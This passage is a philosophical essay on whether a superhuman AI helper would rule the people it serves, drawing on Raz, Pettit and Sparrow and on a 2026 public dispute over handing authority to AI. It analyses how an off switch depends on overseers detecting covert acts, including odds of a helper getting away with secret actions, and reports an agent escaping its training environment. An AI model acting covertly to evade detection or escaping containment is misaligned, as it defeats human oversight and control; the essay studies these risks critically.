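Suppose the second plan will kill the trees in the park, and the helper could spend ten years teaching the townspeople to prefer open lawns. A helper that maximised their satisfaction at each moment would have a reason to do this. One that went by their original preferences would have to protect the trees even if the townspeople would have tired of them anyway. Under Carroll and colleagues' rule, the helper could go ahead only if the plan were good enough for people who loved the trees as well as for people who loved lawns. To apply the rule, the helper would need to know what the town would be like if it had done nothing, and after decades of superhuman help that question might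 have no sensible answer.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But friends usually change each other slowly, and a friend who goes too far will probably be told so. Townspeople who had learned to love lawns would have no complaint, so their helper would not be corrected in this way.

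## When does a superior helper become a ruler?

Suppose the council's helper has never lied to the councillors, pressured them or taught the town to prefer lawns. It carries out every vote. But it also runs the dams, the hospital and the telephone network, and if it decided to ignore a vote, nobody could make it comply. Some philosophers would judge its position by how well the townspeople do under it, and others by whether they could resist it.

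### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took the first approach. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the point of authority is to serve the people under it, by helping them do what they already have reason to do. He made three claims:

1. Authorities should base their orders on reasons that already apply to the people they are ordering. A council may ban houses on a flood plain because residents have reason not to drown, but not because the mayor likes the view.
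2. The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she will probably act better on her own reasons by following his orders than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
3. His order takes the place of some of her reasons. She shouldn't treat it as one more reason to weigh against them.

The benefit often depends on the third claim, though that claim may sound servile. Suppose the council repeatedly has to choose between two options. It picks the better one 70% of the time by itself, and the helper picks it 95% of the time. If the councillors follow the helper only when they agree with it, they will still be right 70% of the time, as if they had no helper. To do better, they must sometimes follow the helper when they think it is wrong.

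Raz also made an exception, stated most clearly in his 2006 article *The Problem of Authority*, that someone has authority only over matters where it is more important to decide well than to decide for oneself. A woman might have a happier marriage if she obeyed a matchmaker who understood her better than she understood herself, but she may still have good reason to choose her own husband.

On this theory, a person can have authority over one matter and not another. Raz suggested that a man who had lived all his life in a riverside village might not be subject to the government's authority over the river's navigation and conservation, presumably because he knew the river better than the officials did. No villager would know the river better than a superhuman helper. The helper could therefore pass Raz's main test on nearly every subject, and only the exception would limit its authority.

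It is hard to say how much the exception covers. The town needs the flood gates opened at the right time, but it should decide for itself what the park is for. If deciding for oneself is worth a fixed amount, the exception will shrink as the helper gets better at everything, much as people lose authority on den Hartogh's view when more is at stake. A defender of Raz could reply that some decisions are valuable mostly because of who makes them. For example, a man would gain little by having a machine choose his friends, however well it chose.

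Raz thought that an authority's subjects must be able to know that it is legitimate. This is a kind of judging requirement, but it applies to the authority's reliability and not to each order. He also thought that people could reject clear mistakes without repeating the authority's reasoning. His example is a sum of thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny. But a total that is off by thousands may look sensible. The councillors could catch obvious mistakes in the helper's plans, but mistakes that aren't obvious might do far more damage.

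The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that someone doesn't gain a right to be obeyed just because others would do better by obeying him. I might save much more for my retirement if I treated a financial expert's advice as orders, but he would have no grounds for complaint if I ignored him. If Darwall is right, the helper might have no right to make the council listen, even if the council would be foolish to disregard it. A helper that gave the town orders would also not be serving it in the ordinary sense, because the town would no longer be directing the work.

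### The kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit took the second approach. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives him an order, because the master could start tomorrow. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. A government interferes with its citizens when it collects taxes, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest what it does.

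Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superhuman AI. He starts from a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if computers took control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many researchers who worry about this want to make sure that AI will be friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not be enough:

1. Someone who can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, whether or not he ever does so.
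2. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest how its holder uses it and stop him if he fails to convince them.
3. A superhuman AI could outwit any attempt to stop it.
4. So even a friendly one would dominate people, and they would not be free.
5. This is a strong reason to halt research that might produce such an AI.

Sparrow takes the third step of his argument from the people he is criticising. They worry about whether AI will be friendly because they think nobody could restrain an unfriendly AI.

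Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it, as the council's helper does. He grants that AI can often be a useful tool for people's own goals. But a government must also be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens who reject its reasons can check its power and, in the end, overthrow it. Citizens would have no such power over a helper that listens only because it likes listening. Sparrow expects that people would try to please such an AI in case it turned against them, as many employees try to anticipate what a boss who can make their lives miserable wants. They would fail what Pettit calls the eyeball test, because they could not look it in the eye as an equal.

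Sparrow argues that people would not be free even if designers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm them, because it could still do so if it wanted to. To leave people free, its design would have to make it incapable of wanting to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that a machine with such fixed desires would be an agent at all. Fixing its idea of people's interests would also be risky, since that idea might come to differ from their own.

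Raz and Pettit would therefore probably disagree about the council's helper. Under Raz's theory, it could have legitimate authority over the dams, because the town is safer if people follow its instructions. But under Pettit's, it dominates the town even though it has carried out every vote.

### If God would also be a master

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why Sparrow's argument matters even if we don't know how likely a good outcome is. Most people will board a plane that might crash, because it will probably land safely. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Likewise, if the best possible outcome of superhuman AI is that we become its pets, and that outcome is bad, we can decide against building it without knowing the odds.

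Luck replies that Sparrow's argument seems to apply equally well to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God's goodness doesn't give people control over him. He might consult them before acting, but they could not overthrow him if they disliked the result, and they could hardly face him as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore apparently hope that God doesn't exist, so people who want God to exist must reject one of its steps.

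Some people would accept this conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Sparrow could also say that nobody is deciding whether to build God, whereas a company that built a superhuman AI would be putting everyone else under its power without asking them.

People usually accept that a perfectly good God would be an agent, even though he could not want to do wrong. Luck suggests that an AI incapable of unfriendly desires might be an agent too. Suppose the makers of the council's helper had made it incapable of wanting anything except what the councillors themselves judged to be good for the town. On Pettit's 1997 definition, it would apparently not dominate them, because its own nature would force it to follow their interests as they saw them. But Luck notes that in 2012 Pettit described arbitrary interference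 as interference that the person affected doesn't control. On that definition, the helper might still dominate the councillors, since they didn't control its nature.

The earlier definition better explains what is wrong with a kind master, who might change his mind tomorrow, whereas this helper could not. The later one explains what the councillors would still lack. Things would go the way they wanted, but they would have no power to make that happen. Such a helper could satisfy people who want only security, but not people who want to run their own town.

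Luck then considers whether losing this kind of freedom might not be so bad. That is a fair question to ask of Sparrow, since even a strong reason to avoid something can be outweighed. For example, a parent might reasonably accept a master if their child would die without a superhuman doctor.

### A switch that nobody knows when to use

Sparrow's argument depends on people being unable to stop the AI. Suppose instead that the council's helper has an off switch that always works, and that the helper would never stop anyone from using it. The councillors could then easily shut the helper down, but because they can't follow its plans, they may never know when they should.

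On Pettit's definition, domination comes in degrees, and the off switch reduces it. The helper could not get away with closing the hospital or cancelling an election, because people would notice and switch it off. It could still do anything they wouldn't notice, such as favouring one neighbourhood when deciding where to send the flood water.

How much the switch helps therefore depends on how likely people are to find out what the helper does. Suppose the councillors have a one in ten chance of discovering each thing it does secretly, and the chances are independent. The helper will probably get away with the first, but its chance of getting away with twenty-two is only about 10% (0.9 to the power of 22), so it would have good reason to behave if it wanted to keep its position. If the councillors have only a one in a thousand chance each time, it will get away with all twenty-two about 98%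 of the time.

The council could also use the switch without judging the help. Roman consuls held office for a year whether they governed well or badly, and the council could similarly replace its helper every ten years. A helper then couldn't stay in power by hiding its mistakes. But the town would sometimes lose a good helper, and it would gain little if the replacement was a copy.

People must also be able to use the switch without suffering serious harm. An employee may have the right to resign, but if she would lose her home by resigning, her boss still has a good deal of power over her. If switching off the helper would also shut down the hospital, the councillors will tolerate a lot before they do it. With the same switch, the town would be freer if it still had its own engineer, and nurses who could work without the helper.

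The power to dismiss a helper is therefore a good defence against open tyranny, even when people understand little of what the helper does, but it offers little protection if the helper controls what they find out.

### The handover dispute

In the autumn of 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies argued publicly about whether humanity should keep the power to overrule AI. The alternative is handover, in which humanity deliberately gives AI systems final authority over its direction.

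The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against Against Handover* that government is a service provider, and that people may automate it like any other. If AI could run courts and flood defences better than officials do, citizens would seem to have the same reason to switch to it as to a better electricity company. This is close to Raz's view that authority is a service, though Raz would exempt matters that people ought to decide for themselves.

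A customer of an electricity company, however, decides what she wants from it and can usually leave. Governments decide what to provide as well as providing it, and they make people who disagree go along. Somebody has to decide whether the town cares more about floods or the trees in its park. If the council decides and an AI system does the rest, the comparison with other services holds. It doesn't hold if the AI decides too, because the AI then has no customer to serve.

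Alexander describes several versions of handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands him to favour the fifth, which he calls "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would let it choose a direction for humanity as well as for itself. He asks why they shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". They would then need to judge the AI only once, instead of judging everything it did afterwards. But if they judged it wrongly, they might have no way to correct the mistake, and Teslo finds it unclear how anyone could ever determine that an AI was so trustworthy.

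She has two further objections, which would apply even to a benevolent AI. The first is about consent, since she can't see where most of humanity would get to agree to such a regime, or what democracy would mean under it. The second is about self-determination, since people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation.

A worldwide vote might answer the first objection but not the second. Suppose 60% of people voted to hand control to the AI. The other 40%, and everyone born later, would live under an authority they had never accepted. Even if the vote had been unanimous, later generations could not reverse it. Holding a new vote every thirty years would help only if the AI obeyed the result and had not shaped what people wanted in the meantime.

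Alexander's side could reply that hardly anyone decides the direction of civilisation now. One voter among millions almost never changes the outcome of an election, and many people live under governments they cannot vote out. For them, a wise and kind AI might be a great improvement. But Pettit's kind master is also an improvement on a cruel one, even though the slave remains a slave. People would lose their collective power to change civilisation's direction if enough of them want to.

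Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October against what he calls the silent consensus, a belief in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force behind society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people in the industry share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

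Teslo met someone with this attitude who worked at one of the big AI companies. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed. People who think this way have little reason to look for alternatives, so the belief could be partly self-fulfilling. It could also be correct, and calling it fatalism doesn't show otherwise.

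### Governing and automating

The dispute soon became one between companies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people should, in many cases, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters argued that once AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take control would be irrational or even unethical. They compared this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once statistics showed that the cars were safer.

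Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he told the *New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives were at stake, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is very close to Raz's exception. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

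Leaders of rival companies objected to handover but did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with handing society over to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, arguing that even if a dictator could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. His view is much closer to Pettit's than to Raz's.

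*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CEO opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let it automate particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from beginning to end. Even then, he would sometimes slow or stop automation, for instance to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

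People disagree about how much the answer settled. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the answer matches Amodei's other public statements and the Axios report was uncharitable. He notes that anyone who lets an AI system write code is already letting it make some decisions.

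The distinction works in many cases. A self-driving car doesn't rule its owner, for example, even though it chooses the lane. She chooses where to go, and she can sell the car if she dislikes how it drives.

Other tasks include decisions about aims. Whoever designs a cancer drug has to decide how much nausea is worth an extra month of life. An AI system that did the whole job would make that decision too, unless someone had asked the patients.

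A helper could also come to govern by taking on enough separate tasks. Suppose the town automates its flood forecasts, then its budget, its planning applications and the hospital's waiting list, and finally the papers that councillors read before they vote. The council still meets, and it never voted for a handover. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Councillors in such a town could govern in name only, approving whatever the helper had prepared. The distinction is still useful because they can ask of each new task whether they could still set its aims and take it back.

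### No better plan

Mowshowitz agrees that handover is deeply unwanted. But as far as he can tell, every alternative its critics suggest is either worse or too unstable to last, unless it involves not building superintelligent AI.

One plan Mowshowitz discusses, from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is for people to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Well-behaved systems would stay ahead of badly behaved ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but objects that even this plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

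Competition is the main reason to expect such plans to be unstable. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, and whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals. Suppose two firms use the same AI system, which takes a minute to make a decision. One firm has a manager spend an hour checking each decision before it takes effect, and the other doesn't check. The second firm will make about sixty decisions in the time the first makes one. If the checks seldom catch anything, the first firm will be tempted to drop them, which would hand its decisions over to the AI without anyone having chosen handover.

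None of this makes handover acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right that people cannot keep control of a superhuman AI, that supports Sparrow's conclusion that they shouldn't build one. But Mowshowitz's complaint is a serious problem for anyone who wants both superhuman AI and human control, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who reject handover while building more and more capable systems.

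### Limiting the gap

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Earlier proposals in this debate mostly ask what people should do once AI is far beyond them. Altman and Brockman would keep the gap small enough that people could still judge and direct the help they got, so nobody would need a new idea of what help is.

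They give much the same reason as Sparrow, warning that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. The first threshold would test whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Companies would need shared rules, because otherwise the cautious ones would fall behind. By its own account, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest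 models for a time in September, after an agent got out of the closed environment where it was training. The company says that this left it at a real disadvantage against its competitors.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*n*, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*n*)^(−1/*n*)

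For example, a model that gives three words in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and would use it alongside other tests.

Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who suggested the measure, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. Faisal adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity is also an odd way to measure a gap between AI and people, because language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most other things. The score would stay the same if a company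 ran a million copies of a model instead of one, although a million copies could do far more.

The proposal would also need someone to set the limits, someone to check that companies kept to them, and a penalty for those that didn't. Constantin notes that the post specifies none of these, nor where the first limit should be. Altman and Brockman hold that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Faisal contrasts their post, which doesn't mention governments, with the detailed legislation for slowing AI development that Amodei had proposed a few hours earlier. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI while running one of the biggest companies that build it. The joke is partly fair, but if one company stopped alone, a less careful one might take its place.

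Monitoring an AI system is also easier than judging its help. A developer might be able to confirm that the council's helper had changed the ground upstream exactly as it said it would, without knowing whether this would prevent floods. The first threshold would therefore protect people better against a helper that defied them than against one whose plans were bad. For people to judge the plans too, the limit may have to be much tighter, as Engels and colleagues' oversight games suggest.

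It also matters who can follow the helper's reasoning. If a limit let a hundred well-equipped auditors follow it, the councillors would still have to rely on the auditors. The auditors would have a good deal of power, but they would be human, and the town could find others to check them. Elon Musk has backed connecting human brains to computers as another way to keep the gap between people and the helper small. This would let the limits loosen sooner, but perhaps only for the people who had the operation.

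The strongest objection to this limit is that a helper people can follow may never find the treatments and inventions that a more capable one would have found, and some people will die who could have lived. Conitzer's humans could not give the ants an antifungal for the same sort of reason. On Raz's theory, this loss counts heavily against the limit, except in matters that people should decide for themselves. On Pettit's, the loss may be acceptable to avoid having a master, provided the limit leaves people able to resist. The council would probably have the wall and more floods, but also a helper it could argue with and dismiss.
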